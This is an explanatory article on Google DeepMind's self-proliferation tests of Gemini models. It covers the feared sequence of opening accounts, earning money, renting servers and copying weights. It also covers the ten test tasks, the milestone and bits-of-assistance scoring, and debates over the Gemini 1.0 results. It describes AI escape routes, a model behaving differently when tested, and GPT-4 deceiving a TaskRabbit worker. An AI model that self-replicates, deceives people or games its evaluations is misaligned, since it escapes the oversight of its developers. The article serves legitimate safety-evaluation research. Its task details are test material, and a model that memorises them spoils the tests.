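# Google DeepMind's self-proliferation tests of its Gemini models, from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 4

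## What self-proliferation is and why Google DeepMind tests for it

Self-proliferation is an AI agent's ability to acquire resources, such as online accounts, money and rented computers, and use them to sustain, copy or improve itself without human help. Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models, published tests of this ability on Gemini 1.0 in March 2024 and repeated them on Gemini 1.5. Its reports on later generations lead with other measures, mainly of machine learning research and situational awareness. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use relevant facts about itself and the setting it runs in.

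AI developers call tests of this kind dangerous capability evaluations. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Gemini 1.0, uses the term for tests of capabilities that "could potentially enable large-scale harm" and describes them as an early warning system that shows where safety work will next need investment. Google's Gemini team also tested hacking, persuasion and deception, situational awareness, and the models' answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. With hacking or weapons, people usually worry that someone will misuse the model. Self-proliferation adds the worry that a system might keep itself running after people have stopped directing it, or while they are trying to shut it down.

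### The feared sequence

Mary Phuong, a Google DeepMind researcher, said in her July 2024 talk *Dangerous Capability Evals* that an AI might set up an email account and a Bitcoin address, then acquire enough resources to keep many instances of itself running (Phuong, 2024). This is a short version of the threat, and the full sequence has about six steps.

The agent starts by opening accounts. Most online services ask for an email address, and a Bitcoin address lets the agent receive and spend money without a bank. Then it needs money, which can come from income or gifts. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) mentions crowdwork (small paid jobs that people do online) and ransomware attacks as possible sources of income. One of the tests that Phuong described checks whether an agent can build a product that people would pay for, and another checks whether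 it can edit a podcast so that a celebrity appears to ask for donations on the agent's behalf.

Once it has money, the agent rents computers from a cloud provider and installs a language model on them. The difficulty depends largely on which model it installs. To make an exact copy of a Gemini agent, the agent or an accomplice would have to steal Gemini's weights, the numbers produced by training, which Google keeps private. The agent could avoid the theft by downloading a model whose weights are public. Shevlane and colleagues include both routes in their description of self-proliferation, which covers an agent that copies out its own code and weights and one that operates many other AI systems.

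If each copy earns more than its computers cost, the surplus pays for more copies, which also earn money. If it earns less, the operation ends when the money runs out. Improvement, the last step, makes a surplus more likely, because a better model or better surrounding software earns more from the same hardware. Phuong's team therefore included machine learning work under self-proliferation, such as doing a simple training run or implementing a research paper from scratch.

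A long sequence gives an agent many chances to fail. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of the six steps, and no retries, would complete all six only about 26% of the time (0.8^6). That is somewhat reassuring, but a real agent could retry failed steps and might not have to work alone. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing capability.

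Google explained its concern in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy published in May 2024 for testing its models for severe risks and responding to the results. A model that could pay for its own expansion could do harm in many ways without being limited by a lack of resources. Google judged that such activity might be especially hard to constrain if well-equipped people misused or supported the model. Closing one account or switching off one server would leave the model's other copies running.

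### Agents, scaffolds and elicitation

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line and a web browser, so it can carry out tasks over many steps. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it those tools, along with memory and prompts. At each turn, the scaffold sends the model its goal and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes its next action, such as a command or a click. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the record and starts the next turn. In a demonstration that Phuong showed, the browser presented a web page as a text list of its elements, and the model worked through the list to search the web.

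The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so testers put effort into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, better tools or further training. Without it, they can miss what a model is able to do. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps significantly raised its performance. Phuong reported that a few weeks of elicitation at Google DeepMind improved results on the company's dangerous capability evaluations by something like 30%. That figure covers the whole set of evaluations and is not a measure of how much self-proliferation scores changed.

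Google's 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework* includes in a model's capabilities whatever "reasonably foreseeable" scaffolding and further training would add. This standard is demanding because a test measures only how a model performs in one scaffold after a certain amount of effort, and someone with more time or a better idea may get better results from the same model. A poor self-proliferation score is therefore closer to a lower bound on the model's capabilities than to a measurement of them.

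### Where the tests came from

Google DeepMind's interest in self-proliferation goes back at least to May 2023, when Shevlane and 20 co-authors, including Phuong, proposed that developers test models for extreme risks. They came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and several research institutes. By extreme they meant tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable disruption to the social and political order. They listed self-proliferation as one of nine dangerous capabilities. In a summary for general readers, *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, Shevlane (2023) called it plausible, though uncertain, that future systems would be able to fine-tune and operate other high-risk AI systems on cloud computing platforms.

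The proposal distinguishes capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test its propensity to use its capabilities harmfully. It predicts that propensity will be much harder to test. An agent's statement that it does not object to being shut down, for example, is weak evidence of how it would behave if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. As a rule of thumb, the proposal recommends that developers initially set propensity aside and treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned.

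Google DeepMind's self-proliferation tests measure capability. Testers give the agent a task and see how far it gets, so a success would not show that Gemini would attempt the task unprompted. Failure can be more informative, because a model that cannot rent a server poses no danger of renting one, whatever its tendencies. This holds only if the model performed as well as it could during the test. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a model with enough situational awareness could behave as its developers wish during a test and differently afterwards, which gives developers a reason to test situational awareness alongside self-proliferation.

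When the proposal appeared, ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. When testing GPT-4, the team used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues cited the episode as a hazard of testing in the real world, and added that a badly managed test could, in the extreme case, lead to actual proliferation.

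ARC Evals, later renamed METR, described the work more fully in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), by Kinniment and colleagues. The paper uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges "in the wild". The researchers gave agents 12 tasks relevant to this ability, and the agents completed only the easiest. The Gemini team cited this study in *Gemini* when it described testing agents on "difficult tasks relevant to acquiring resources and self-improving".

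The two 2023 papers define the threat differently. Shevlane and colleagues include escape, in which the model exploits a flaw in the system that holds it or wins over an engineer. Kinniment and colleagues don't require escape, so their definition also covers a model that is already outside its developer's control because it was stolen or published. Google's 2024 policy also left escape out of its definition, describing a model that acquires resources and uses them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. The policy classed this danger as misuse, whereas Phuong, summarising METR's work two months later, wrote of an AI "going rogue".

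Agents have improved a great deal since 2023. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing command-line agents, reports that Pan and colleagues have since found that 11 of 32 systems could already acquire resources and replicate themselves. This count is second-hand, and it doesn't show how the systems did at each step, which matters because some steps don't depend on others. Copying a model onto another machine, for instance, requires no income.

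### How likely Google DeepMind thought it was

Phuong called self-proliferation "perhaps one of the less likely threat models". Earlier in the same talk, she had said that the company considered the seven threat models in its new policy particularly likely and particularly tractable, and those seven included autonomy risks. The two remarks are compatible if she meant that self-proliferation was among the less likely threats on that list, but she did not say so.

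Self-proliferation is still worth testing for, even though it is unlikely. Google described the possible harm as large and difficult to predict, and an early warning is most useful when a problem would be hard to reverse. Some of the skills involved also contribute to other risks. The ability to train models, for example, is equally relevant to the danger that AI might speed up AI research beyond what anyone can manage, which the 2024 policy treated as a separate domain.

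Phuong called the link between evaluations and threat models "very rough" and said that none of the evaluations was yet "at threshold", meaning hard enough that a pass would justify drastic action. In the product-building task, for example, an agent that builds something people will buy has a skill the threat requires, but it has not shown that it can pay the rent on its servers month after month or stay online while a cloud provider tries to remove it. On this view, a pass is mainly a reason to write harder tests, while failure on tasks much easier than actual self-proliferation suggests a margin of safety, provided the elicitation was good.

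The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level as a capability level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures against it. Slightly below that level is an alert threshold, and a model that reaches the threshold may reach the Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. The 2024 version had a Critical Capability Level for autonomy, which Google has since dropped.

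### The Gemini generations

Google has released Gemini in numbered generations, most of them in several sizes. Gemini 1.0 came as Ultra, the most capable, then Pro, and Nano, for phones and other devices. Later generations added a Flash line. Many of the dates below come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the short documents that describe its models' design, limits and test results. The index lists when each card was published or last updated, which can be well after the model's release. The date for Gemini 2.5 comes from the label on its first version in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*. The dates for Gemini 4 come from Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced on 30 September, and a second announcement by Kavukcuoglu on 13 October.

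| Generation | Date | What the date marks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | First release |
| Gemini 1.5 | Early 2024 | 1.5 Pro, two or three months after 1.0 Ultra by Phuong's account |
| Gemini 2.0 | April 2025 | Last update of the cards for 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite |
| Gemini 2.5 | March 2025 | First experimental version of 2.5 Pro |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | Card for 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 | February 2026 | Card for 3.1 Pro |
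| Gemini 3.5 to 3.8 | May to September 2026 | Cards for four successive Flash models |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | General release, two weeks after the first announcement |

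## How the tests are scored: whole tasks, milestones and expert hints

Google DeepMind's March 2024 paper includes ten self-proliferation tasks. Toby Shevlane counted 52 tasks across all the dangerous capabilities in the paper, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #57*. Anyone can now run a version of the ten self-proliferation tasks from Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests. The instructions are in *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

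### The ten tasks

| Purpose | Task | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring resources | Bitcoin wallet | Set up a wallet and an address that can receive money |
| | Tracking an employee | Find out about a person's movements |
| | Building a product | Make something that people would pay for |
| | Celebrity endorsement | Edit a podcast so that a celebrity appears to ask for donations |
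| Setting up infrastructure | Email setup | Open an email account |
| | Installing a model | Get a language model running on a cloud computer |
| | Installing a web agent | Set up software that lets a model use the web |
| Self-improvement | Inference efficiency | Make a model cheaper or faster to run |
| | Distillation | Train a small model to imitate a larger one |
| | Implementing a paper | Turn a research paper into working code |

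UK AISI lists the tasks in numerical order without grouping them, and other groupings would be reasonable. For example, a Bitcoin wallet could equally count as infrastructure. Tracking an employee fits least well under any heading, because an agent can't spend information about someone's movements, though it could use it to make a fraudulent message more convincing.

Some tasks leave out parts of the threat because, according to the setup instructions, the tester does them in advance. Before the model-installation task, the tester supplies the names of virtual machines on Google's cloud and an access token for Hugging Face, a website that hosts public models. The agent could therefore pass without being able to rent a computer or steal model weights. For the distillation task, the tester supplies a Hugging Face token and a key to Google's programming interface, which an agent operating on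 its own would have to obtain itself.

### From whole runs to milestones

The simplest way to score a task is to run it from start to finish several times and count the successes. This measure, called end-to-end success, is easy to interpret but gives little information about tasks the agent nearly always fails. If an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, it needs 1,000 runs on average to produce one success, which is impractical when each run involves a browser, a server and a person watching.

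Testers divide a task into milestones and test each one separately. The three milestones in the Bitcoin wallet task are downloading wallet software, creating a wallet and generating an address. The agent needs a web browser only for the download, so testers can run the other two with just a command line. They start the agent on a machine that already has the software to test wallet creation, and give it a finished wallet to test address generation.

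Google DeepMind's team prepared these starting points from a solution written by a person, according to Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, an outside study of the scoring methods. To estimate the agent's chance of completing the whole task, the testers multiply the success rates:

P(whole task) = P(software) × P(wallet, given the software) × P(address, given the wallet)

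Suppose a task has three milestones and an agent has a 20% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing the whole task is 0.8%, so ten end-to-end runs would produce no successes about 92% of the time. Ten runs of each milestone would take about as much work, but about 71% of the time they would produce at least one success on all three. The testers could then roughly estimate the agent's chance of completing the whole task.

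Højmark and colleagues proved that this advantage is general. If an agent can complete a task only by passing its milestones in order, the milestone estimate never varies more from one round of testing to the next than a count of whole successes does, given the same number of runs for each milestone as for the whole task. Their proof comes down to an inequality, in which p₁ to pₙ are the milestone success rates and p is their product:

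(1/p₁ − 1) + (1/p₂ − 1) + … + (1/pₙ − 1) ≤ 1/p − 1

In the invented example, the left side is 12 and the right side is 124, so with many runs the milestone estimate would have about a tenth of the variance. The proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the result also holds with the exact formula.

### Expert best-of-N

If an agent fails a milestone in all ten unguided runs, its estimated success rate is zero for both that milestone and the whole task. A model that comes close to succeeding can therefore get the same score as one that is nowhere near, so testers need another way to tell them apart.

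Google DeepMind used expert best-of-N, which UK AISI described in an earlier version of its instructions. At each step, the agent proposes N possible actions (16 by default) instead of one. The software ranks them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. The scaffold carries out that action, and the process repeats until the agent completes the milestone or runs out of attempts.

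The expert can only choose among actions the model proposes, so every command and click still comes from the model. The lower a model tends to rank good actions, the more help it needs.

### Bits of assistance

Google DeepMind measures this help in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such questions can pick out one option from four, and three can pick out one from eight. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, and it carries fewer on average if some options are likelier than others.

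In an invented example, an expert guides an agent through a milestone by making three choices, each among ten equally likely options. The help comes to 3 × log₂ 10, or about 10 bits, and an agent choosing at random would match all three choices about once in 1,000 attempts. If each choice had only four options, the help would come to 3 × log₂ 4, or 6 bits, and the agent would match them about once in 64 attempts. Each additional bit of help therefore means that an agent choosing at random would be half as likely to succeed without it.

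In expert best-of-N, the software ranks the options before the expert chooses, so some are more likely to be picked than others. The scoring rule accounts for this by counting log₂(i(i + 1)) bits against the agent when the expert picks the action in position i.

In information theory, an outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. The rule applies this formula and assumes that the expert will pick the action in position i with probability 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Each probability equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so when the first N are added, the intermediate terms cancel and leave 1 − 1/(N + 1), which approaches 1 as the list gets longer.

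| Position of the chosen action | Assumed probability | Charge in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1/20 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 1/72 | 6.2 |
| 16 | 1/272 | 8.1 |

Højmark and colleagues considered these probabilities reasonable, partly because they fall slowly with position. If each position were instead half as likely as the one before, the sixteenth action would take 16 bits. Even so, from the fourth position onwards, the rule assigns more than the 4 bits needed to choose among 16 equally likely options. This doesn't contradict the log₂ N limit, because that limit applies to an average over many choices and a single unlikely choice can exceed it.

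For cases where none of the proposed actions is useful, Phuong described a last resort in which a person demonstrates the solution and testers measure the probability p that the model would have produced it. The demonstration counts as −log₂ p bits of help. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and p is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token in turn. A demonstration of 40 tokens, each with a probability of one half, would count as 40 bits.

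That figure depends partly on how the person writes. A longer demonstration of the same action usually takes more bits, even if the action is no harder. The model might also solve the problem in a way that the person didn't think of, so p is a lower limit on its chance of success, and the number of bits is an upper limit on the help it needs.

Phuong said that milestones, expert choices and demonstrations can be combined into one measure of how many bits an AI needs to finish a task. Success rates convert to bits in the same way as other probabilities, so a milestone that an agent passes half the time counts as 1 bit.

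In another invented example, an agent attempts the Bitcoin wallet task. It downloads the software in five runs out of ten, which adds 1 bit to the total, and creates the wallet every time, which adds nothing. It never generates an address unaided, but succeeds after an expert picks its first, third and second suggestions at successive steps. Those choices add 1.0, 3.6 and 2.6 bits. The total is about 8.2 bits, equivalent to a success rate of 1 in 288.

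### Why a continuous score was wanted

When a model fails a test, its developer wants to know how long it will be before a later model passes. Phuong called this the "time to trigger" and wanted a way to estimate it. Pass-or-fail scores are little help in estimating it, because a series of failures looks the same whether the models are improving quickly or not at all.

The problem is worse for long tasks, where one mistake can ruin a run. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any error causes failure. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task in about 8% of runs. At 99%, it will complete about 61%. Højmark and colleagues point out that such small improvements can look like the sudden appearance of a new ability.

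Phuong hoped that bits of assistance would change more smoothly than end-to-end scores, so that researchers could plot them over time and project when a model would pass. In an invented example, three successive models need 60, 40 and 20 bits on the same task, and a straight line through those scores reaches zero with the next model. End-to-end scoring might show only three failures, with no sign that the next model could pass.

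A projection like this is reliable only if each model's score reflects its ability on the task and the scale still works the same way when models get close to passing. There are reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### Do milestones predict whole tasks?

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks of their own, several adapted from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. The tasks included debugging a program, analysing a spreadsheet of food sales and following puzzles through a series of folders. The researchers chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should favour the method. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, and ran each whole task and each milestone 100 times.

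They then graded the whole runs in two ways. Under the strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in the right order. The actual success rate then fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. When the researchers graded only the final answer, the actual rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the milestone estimate was too low for all ten.

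This is because agents often reached the right answer by a different route. They might change the order of the steps, skip one or use a method that the task's designer hadn't considered. Any fixed set of milestones leaves out some of these routes. Anyone worried about self-proliferation cares about the outcome, such as whether an agent can obtain a working Bitcoin address by any method.

How much this matters depends on the task. It is hard to think of a way to generate a Bitcoin address without wallet software, so the milestones for that task probably miss little. The milestones for the product-building task put signing up for an outside data service before installing the website's software, but the agent could do these in either order. Google DeepMind's team found it hard to define milestones at all for a task involving a computer worm.

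Starting each milestone from a clean, human-written solution can push the estimate in the opposite direction, because the agent doesn't have to deal with problems its own earlier work would have left in a real run, such as badly organised files and half-finished accounts.

One of the ten tasks in the outside study shows the difficulty. The agent had to modify a short program, run it and modify it again. GPT-3.5-turbo passed the first milestone in only seven of 100 runs, and its solutions were poor. The researchers estimated a success rate of 0.1% for the whole task when they started the second milestone from those solutions, and 4.3% when they started it from a human-written one. The measured rate under strict grading was 1%, but this is also very uncertain because it comes from a single success in 100 runs.

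Fixed milestones make an agent look less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. Clean starting points may make it look more capable than it is, but the two biases don't reliably cancel out. A model can also succeed on most parts of a task and still be unable to do the whole. In later tests of self-replication, UK AISI found that models up to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on many components but did not yet pose a credible threat.

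### How far to trust the expert scores

Expert best-of-N did much worse in the same study. The researchers converted bits back into success rates and compared them with how often the models got the final answer right without help. Six of the ten tasks show the pattern:

| Task | Correct final answers | Milestone estimate | Best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated doubling of a number | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
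| Food sales analysis | 95% | 77% | 5.5% |
| Quantities of freon gas | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Puzzles in a series of folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Debugging a program | 40% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Modifying a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The best-of-N estimates were too low for all ten tasks and had little relation to the actual success rates. The main reason is that every step counts as at least 1 bit, even when the model's first suggestion is right. The doubling task, for example, has eight milestones. Eight steps at 1 bit each come to 8 bits, which gives an estimated success rate of 1 in 256, or about 0.4%, but the model almost always completed the task.

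Højmark and colleagues used this 1-bit minimum to argue that no formula can turn bits into reliable success rates. If someone adds trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to the end of an easy task, each step adds at least 1 bit but barely changes the chance of success. With enough of these steps, the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, even though it is still easy.

The comparison is harsh on the method. Google DeepMind used the expert only on tasks where an agent had failed ten times, whereas most of the tasks in the study were ones that the models could often complete. The study also used only three expert runs per task. And Phuong wanted to measure progress, which doesn't require accurate success rates. If the same minimum number of bits applies to every model on a given task, a fall in the number of bits may still reflect a real improvement.

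That defence works best when two models are both far from passing. It fails near the point where one succeeds, because the scoring method changes. For example, a hypothetical 30-step milestone would score at least 30 bits with an expert's help, however good the model's suggestions were. A slightly better model that passed one unguided run in ten would need no expert, and its score would be only 3.3 bits, based on its success rate. A straight line drawn through the earlier scores would not predict that drop. Luck could also produce the same gap between two identical models, since a model with a true success rate of 10% fails ten runs in a row about 35% of the time.

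The score also depends on who the expert is. One expert may accept the model's first suggestion as good enough, which counts as 1 bit of help, while another may choose the sixth because it is better, which counts as 5.4 bits. Choosing the better suggestion may or may not reduce the help needed later. A single guided run does not show how much the total would change with a different expert.

Scores on very hard tasks are also noisy because developers tune their models mainly on tasks the models can already do. On much harder tasks, tuning can change the probabilities a model assigns to different actions without making it better or worse at the work. A model that has become more confident in its wrong answers, for instance, will give a lower probability to a correct demonstration. Zvi raised the broader objection that Google DeepMind's tests could fail to show which of two models is more capable.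 That dispute began with the Gemini 1.0 results.

### The public version

Outsiders can check some of this themselves with Inspect Evals, a collection of tests. Arcadia Impact maintains it under contract to UK AISI, as Jay, Arcadia Impact's head of technology and standards, explained in a forum comment. The tests run on Inspect, separate software that a different team develops.

By default, a person must approve every step the agent takes. UK AISI explains in its instructions that the agent has unrestricted access to the web and to local files, so it could send spam, download something malicious or permanently delete files. Testers who trust a model can approve some kinds of action automatically, such as terminal commands. Human approval slows testing. It may also affect the result, because the agent has to find another way forward if the reviewer blocks a harmful action.

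The maintainers encrypt the solutions and hints for the milestones because a model trained on them could pass by remembering the answers. The password is in the public instructions, so encryption keeps the answers out of automatically collected training data but doesn't stop a person, or an agent with a browser, from looking them up.

The current version supports only end-to-end runs and milestones. The maintainers removed expert best-of-N because it was broken, and they invite anyone who wants the method to recover and repair the old code. Until someone does, outside testers can use the collection to count the tasks and milestones a new model passes, but not to measure how many bits of expert help it needs on the ones it fails.

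## Gemini 1.0: the first results and the dispute over Pro and Ultra

Google DeepMind tried out the self-proliferation tests in January 2024 on agents built from Gemini 1.0 Pro and the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra. In *Gemini*, Google's Gemini team summarized the results in one sentence, writing that the testers "did not find that the agents were close to succeeding on most such tasks".

"Most" suggests that the agents came close on a few tasks, but the team didn't name those tasks or compare the two models. It gave slightly more detail on hacking, where Ultra solved various entry-level challenges but every model struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning. Self-proliferation tasks need a lot of both, so it is not surprising that the agents struggled with them too.

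The March 2024 study found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.0 across the four areas it covered, but it flagged early warning signs. Allan Dafoe, a co-author who helps lead the Google DeepMind team that runs the tests, later gave approximate scores on a five-point scale in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. He called the scale "very subjective", although the measurements behind it were more quantitative.

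| Area | Score out of 5, by Dafoe's account | What the Gemini team reported |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and deception | 3 | Deceived or influenced people in some cases, with mixed results overall |
| Hacking | 1 to 2 | Ultra solved various entry-level challenges |
| Self-proliferation | 2 | Not close to succeeding on most tasks |
| Situational awareness | 1 to 2 | Without hints, generally failed to notice chances to change its own surroundings |

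These scores are second-hand, and Dafoe did not explain what separates a 2 from a 3. Persuasion scored highest, so the early warning signs may have had more to do with persuasion than with self-proliferation.

Independent groups also tested Ultra over several weeks, including for autonomous replication. Google let them design their own tests and write their own reports, but gave them access only to the finished model, mostly with its safety filters on, and not to the weights or the version before fine-tuning. *Gemini* describes these arrangements but gives no findings, so the tests add little to the public evidence.

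Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, welcomed the study because Google DeepMind had at last described its tests in detail. He also pointed out that the company had run them a month after it released Gemini 1.0 in December, too late to inform the release, and that it had not yet made specific commitments about when it would assess extreme risks or how the results would affect its decisions on security, training and deployment.

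In a post that Zvi quoted, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind justified the tests by arguing that if AI systems become highly capable in risky domains, people ought to mitigate the risks. The team built the tests to find out whether AI systems had become that capable. Two months later, Google published its first policy for mitigating the risks in the *Frontier Safety Framework*.

### Did the smaller model do better?

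The comparison between the two models puzzled Zvi. Other tests had shown that Ultra was more capable than Pro, yet Ultra did worse on many of the persuasion tasks. He then looked at the study's graph of self-proliferation results and concluded that Pro had done better on five tasks out of nine. (The study had ten self-proliferation tasks, and he did not explain why he counted nine.)

He thought that Google had damaged Ultra during fine-tuning, leaving it not much better than Pro for many practical purposes, or that the tests were "getting something very wrong", or both. The second possibility is more worrying for safety, because if a stronger model can score worse than a weaker one, a low score gives little reassurance about what a model can do.

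A co-author of the study, speaking personally and not for Google DeepMind, replied online that Zvi had read the graph backwards. Lower scores were better because they meant that a model needed less help, so Pro had done better on four tasks, not five. All four were very difficult, and both models were extremely far from solving them. Ultra had done better on the easier tasks. The co-author advised against reading much into the exact numbers for the hard tasks and thought the differences between the models on those tasks were probably smaller than the noise.

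The co-author had a separate explanation for the persuasion results. In one test, the model tried to get a person to click on a link, and repeating the request worked surprisingly well. The co-author doubted that the models had chosen persistence as a strategy, and thought it more likely that they had learned to follow their instructions short-sightedly, trying again in each message, so a subtler model could have scored worse.

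Self-proliferation tasks leave less room for this kind of accident. A Bitcoin address either works or it doesn't, regardless of how the agent communicated while setting it up. Some human judgement is still involved when an expert chooses among the agent's suggestions.

### What the reply settles

By itself, the corrected count only slightly weakens Zvi's objection. If a test had an 80% chance of picking out the stronger model on each task, and the tasks were independent, Ultra would lead on four or fewer of the nine tasks about 2% of the time, and on five or fewer about 9% of the time. Five out of nine is better than four, but still a poor result for a test that is supposed to reflect capability.

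The co-author's better argument is about which tasks Ultra lost. If the score is informative on tasks within reach but mostly noise on tasks far out of reach, we would expect Ultra to lead on the easier tasks and the results to be mixed on the rest. Ultra did lead on the easier tasks, but the other results fit less well, because Pro led on all four of the very hard tasks. If each of those comparisons were a coin toss, Pro would lead on all four one time in 16, which is unlikely but not remarkable.

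The co-author also suggested that fine-tuning might have made Ultra more confident, even in its wrong answers on the hard tasks. This would be a bias. Running the test more times would average out noise, but it would only measure the bias more precisely, not remove it.

Either explanation implies a weakness in bits of assistance, a measure Google DeepMind wanted mainly for tasks that models fail. If the measure can't reliably rank two models on the hardest of those tasks, researchers can't use small score changes on them to predict when a later model will succeed.

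The measure could still pick up large changes. For example, if repeated tests of one model on a hard task gave scores that varied by 20 bits, a 5-bit gap between Pro and Ultra would mean nothing, but an 80-bit drop in the next generation would be hard to attribute to chance. The measure may also be useful on moderately difficult tasks, which a model fails unaided but could finish with a few good hints. Counting milestones is cruder but avoids the problem, and the count rose with Gemini 1.5.

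The dispute has less effect on the main safety finding, because neither agent came close to completing the hardest tasks, whichever of them needed slightly less help. Zvi's objection is stronger against comparing models or predicting progress than against the conclusion that both agents failed.

The study included tasks that neither model came close to completing. The co-author explained why after Zvi asked how a dangerous capability test differs from an ordinary benchmark, since both measure what a model can do. The co-author said that developers use benchmarks to improve their models, so they usually want tasks on which current models show some signs of success. A dangerous capability test is used to judge whether a certain kind of harm is plausible, and it can be useful even if every current model fails it completely.

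Zvi suggested working out which ordinary benchmark results indicate that a model can do dangerous things. The co-author agreed that this would save a lot of time but expected it to be hard, and thought developers would need to run both kinds of test.

### Scaffolding and elicitation

Zvi also objected to the scaffolding, the software around the models. He quoted Toby Shevlane's statement that the team had used "only minimal scaffolding", and replied that such a test shows only what a model can do with minimal scaffolding. In his view, a true test would give the model the same tools it will have when the outcome matters.

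The co-author corrected this too, saying that Shevlane's statement was about the persuasion tests, in which the models had hidden reasoning steps and no tools. The other tests used "a decent bit of scaffolding", because a model could not operate a command line or a browser without it.

This answers the factual point, but a scaffold that lets an agent use a browser may still fall well short of Zvi's standard. The co-author named elicitation as a priority for future work, including better scaffolds, better tools and fine-tuning on particular tasks. Four months later, Phuong said the team had recently started this work. The January results therefore seem to predate most of it and probably understate what Gemini 1.0 could have done.

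Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that it often takes months of experimentation to find out everything a model can do. Gemini 1.0 had been out for about a month when the team tested it.

Dafoe gave two examples of how much elicitation can improve a model's performance. Project Zero, a security research group at Google, found that language models did much better on hacking tasks when they had an interactive environment, suitable tools and space to reason. OpenAI's o1, as he understood it, was an older model with new scaffolding and fine-tuning, which made it much better at a number of tasks.

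Better elicitation would probably have helped most on tasks where the agents could already pass some milestones. It would make little practical difference on tasks where an agent had almost no chance of passing any, so failures on those tasks are the most convincing evidence that the Gemini 1.0 agents lacked the ability.

Another reader wanted the team to test base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The reader worried that this training might suppress an ability without removing it. A member of the team replied that base models would score much worse. To that team member, barring some basic error, even a one-in-a-million chance that the base version of the tested model would do better felt too high.

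That seems right for self-proliferation, because an agent has to pursue a goal through many steps, and a base model tends to continue whatever text it receives instead of carrying out a request. The team member accepted that a fine-tuned model will sometimes stop talking about an ability without openly refusing, but did not think that testing base models would solve this. The reader was not persuaded, and argued that testers should assume a fine-tuned model keeps any dangerous ability they find in its base version. The two positions are compatible in practice, because a developer can fine-tune a model to be helpful without training it to refuse, and then test that version.

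### The superforecasters

The evaluations are supposed to trigger some time before a capability becomes dangerous, and Shevlane's announcement included a graph of this safety buffer. Zvi pointed out that the graph assumed gradual improvement. He thought this assumption would hold if the buffer was large enough, but that the buffer might have to be very large.

To estimate how much time there was, Google DeepMind hired eight superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that they came from the Swift Centre and that their task was to predict when models would reach certain scores on the tests. He said they were well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time.

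Phuong described the exercise a little differently. She said the forecasters predicted when frontier models would reach certain Critical Capability Levels, and generally agreed it would be soon, "2025 or 2027 for some of the critical capability levels". She dated the exercise to late 2023, several months before Google published the policy that defined those levels, so she may have been using the policy's terms for what were originally questions about test scores.

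The difference affects how alarming the dates are. According to Phuong, none of the tests was yet "at threshold", so a model could reach a forecast score and still be well short of a Critical Capability Level. On Dafoe's account, 2025 might be when a model would do well on some of the tests, while on Phuong's it might be when a model could pose a severe risk.

Phuong did not say which capabilities the dates referred to. The 2024 policy covered autonomy, hacking, biological threats and machine learning research, and the dates could refer to any of these. Neither she nor Dafoe connected 2025 or 2027 to self-proliferation in particular.

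This makes the forecasts hard to check, but the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro give some indication. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the Gemini team reported that the versions tested by mid-2025 had not reached any Critical Capability Level. The tests covered hacking, machine learning research, deceptive alignment (in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The model had improved enough at hacking that Google decided to test more often and to speed up its preparations for the first Critical Capability Level for hacking.

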